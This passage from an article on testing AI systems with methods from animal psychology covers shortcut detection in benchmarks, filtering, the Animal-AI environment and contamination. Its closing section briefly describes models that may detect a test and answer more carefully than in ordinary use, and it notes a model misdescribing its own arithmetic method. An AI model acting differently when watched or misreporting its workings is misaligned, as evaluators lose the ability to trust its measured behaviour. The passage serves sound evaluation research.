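If the model nearly always gets certain items wrong, it may lack a piece of knowledge, or something in the wording may trigger the shortcut. Rewording the items helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose the model fails whenever the ends are described as having "bungs" but succeeds when the word is "plugs". The experimenter can ask, in a new context, whether a marble can get past a bung. A wrong answer suggests the model does not know the word. If the model answers correctly but still fails the original items, the wording is probably triggering the shortcut.

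A larger change tests how far the rule extends. The test could replace the marble in a pipe with a parcel on a conveyor belt, with locked doors at both ends and a hatch above a waiting van. A model that has learned only about pipes should do worse on these items even if it knows all the words.

Sohail and colleagues used a fuller version of this approach for the game between an employee and an employer. They fitted rival strategies to each player's successive choices. In one strategy, the player learns only from their own winnings. In another, which fitted people best, the player also anticipates how their moves will influence the opponent. The researchers also checked whether this strategy could reproduce the players' behaviour, because a strategy can fit better than its rivals and still describe the players badly.

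### Let a simple program take the test

Before testing a language model, the experimenter should find out how well a program that cannot reason does on the same test. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, did this for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They trained a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature of a text, on some items from each benchmark and tested it on others. The features were mostly single words and pairs of neighbouring words.

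They measured its success with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

If guessing scores 50% and the program scores 80%, κ is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. On 9 of the 19 benchmarks, κ was above 0.2, the researchers' threshold for a small but detectable effect. It was above 0.6 on a test of spatial inferences and on one about corporate lobbying.

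Language models may not take a shortcut even when a benchmark allows it, so Pacchiardi and colleagues compared the scores of 44 models on items the program had got right and items it had got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer tended to do better on the items it had got right. The evidence was only moderate, and the researchers did not consider it conclusive because those items may simply have been easier.

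A program that only adds up separate cues should score no better than chance on the marble test's agreement and conflict items. The answer depends on which side the hole is on and whether the ends have plugs, and in a balanced set neither fact helps without the other. A one-layer network cannot learn to match colours for the same reason. If the program scored well above chance, it would mean that the experimenter had left in an unintended cue.

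A stronger check for shortcuts uses a language model. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a small model only the text of questions about videos or images. They split each benchmark into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding in videos, training raised the model's score from 25 to 43 although it received no video. It could learn, for example, that the answer to more than half of the counting questions was "2".

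Training barely improved scores on MMMU, a benchmark that requires a lot of factual knowledge. Yet GPT-4o correctly answered 52% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, probably by using knowledge from its original training. An experimenter can remove a bias in the answers by changing how often each one is correct, but questions that a model can answer from general knowledge need rewriting or replacing.

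Deleting predictable questions can help, but it can also change what a test measures. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. For one model trained on similar questions, the advantage of seeing the video grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while deleting as many questions at random left it at 12.4. But the filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2% of the easy ones, so the shortened test measured a different mix of skills.

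Filtering can also miss shortcuts. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model trained on the answer options without the questions scored 87% on the benchmark HellaSwag. It scored 93% on GoldenSwag, a filtered version of HellaSwag, although models that were only prompted with the options had done worse on GoldenSwag than on the original.

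*BenchMarker* (2026) looks for suspicious items by having three strong models answer without seeing the question and taking a majority vote. However, *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models' written reasoning in such tests often went beyond simple cues, so a model that finds the answer without the question may have reasoned its way there. Logistic regression detects fewer shortcuts, but when it succeeds, the result is easier to interpret.

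### Where the published principles differ

Mitchell, Rane and colleagues, and Voudouris and colleagues each recommend testing rival explanations and varying the items when using methods from psychology to test AI systems, but they differ on what to conclude from ambiguous evidence. In *Position*, Rane and colleagues invoke Morgan's Canon and advise researchers to try the simplest explanation first. Voudouris and colleagues, who worry equally about overestimating and underestimating AI systems, give no explanation priority. Their approach suits the marble test better, because a score of 26 is no more evidence for the shortcut than for the rule.

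They also differ on how to describe a success whose cause is unknown. Rane and colleagues recommend calling it "functional". Biologists use the word this way when they say that meerkats functionally teach their pups by bringing them injured prey, regardless of what the adults know about the pups' abilities. Mitchell urges researchers to investigate the mechanism immediately, and accepts a model's stated rule as a first approximation. Claude has described its own method of addition incorrectly, which is a reason to prefer the "functional" label until other evidence supports the stated rule. Only Mitchell includes publishing negative results among her principles.

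Rane and colleagues also advise against testing language models on physical problems, because the models have no direct experience of the physical world and may fail for that reason. By this argument, the marble test needs a version without moving objects, such as one about a message that must leave an office by one of two routes. Voudouris and Cheke, by contrast, helped put language models in a simulated physical world.

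### Language models in a virtual animal laboratory

That world is Animal-AI, a three-dimensional game that researchers released in 2019. The player controls a ball in a square arena, collecting green and yellow spheres (the food) and avoiding red ones. Ramps, tunnels, transparent walls and movable blocks let experimenters rebuild tests from animal research. The first contest had more than 60 entrants, and the organisers tested their programs on secret tasks. The organisers then published all 900 tasks, in ten levels that run from fetching visible food to tracking hidden objects and using tools.

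Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, gave 40 of these tasks to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. An earlier study had given the same tasks to 59 children aged six to ten. Each model received a picture of the arena, wrote short commands to move or turn, then received another picture. It could write out its thoughts before acting. Each model attempted each task three times.

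The models completed some tasks on the first two levels but succeeded only occasionally on later ones. The children did better on every level. No model beat the contest's ten best programs, which their designers had trained in this environment. Adding a worked example to the prompt made no consistent difference on the three easiest levels.

Much of the gap may have come from the controls. The children could adjust their movement continuously, while the models had to commit to a whole movement and often just missed the food. A model that turned all the way round saw nothing on the way, so it could miss food at its side. The models were also limited to 30 sets of commands per task. They date from 2024, and newer ones might do much better.

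To separate poor control from poor reasoning, researchers need tasks that require the same movements but not the ability in question. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) describes a set of tasks based on a test in which an experimenter hides food under one of three cups. Of these, 359 require remembering a hidden object and 239 do not. A player that fails both kinds may simply be bad at steering, while one that fails only the memory tasks probably has trouble with hidden objects.

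*The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) describes a newer version of the game that can recreate more animal experiments. It adds buttons, food dispensers and signs that display symbols. Experimenters can also hold the player still while it watches food disappear, or turn out the lights. The task library now includes over 12,000 tests of object permanence. Researchers could use the signs to adapt Call's comparison of causal and arbitrary cues. In one task, a ramp would show where food will roll, and in another, a symbol would mark the place.

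Other researchers have built simpler worlds. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt the trap tube on a grid for programs that learn from reward. One program, given an extra reward for exploring, learned the original task in all five training runs but failed every version that differed from it. After training on many varied versions, it solved 24% of tasks that could combine several kinds of change, but none of the tasks in which only the objects' colours changed. *CheeseBench* (2026) adapts published rodent experiments for language models. The only feedback is a numerical reward, so its instructions cannot hint at the answer.

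### What remains difficult

An experimenter can't control what text a model was trained on. Published papers describe the rooks' tube and its solutions, so a model could get 36 conflict items right by reproducing those solutions. Using a newly invented apparatus reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Writing new items from a published template protects less against shortcuts than it seems to. Brown and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 questions made by applying VSI-Bench's templates to other scenes. The model's score on VSI-Bench without the videos rose by 18.8 points, though it had not trained on any of the test questions. An experimenter who reuses the marble template should therefore change the structure of the problem as well as the names and objects.

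Keeping items secret also has limits. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the experimenter has to send the items there and trust the developer not to train on them. François Chollet, who created ARC, published 800 of his first 1,000 puzzles and kept 200 for private tests. He made a separate "semi-private" set of 100 for commercial models such as o3.

Models may also detect that they are being tested. A model trained on text about conflict items could pass them by choosing the less obvious answer. Mixing in agreement items, where the obvious answer is correct, would expose this strategy. It would not expose a model that detected the whole design and answered more carefully than it does in ordinary use. To check for this, the experimenter could put the same choice in an everyday request, such as how to get a ring out of a blocked pipe, and see whether the model makes the same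 mistakes.
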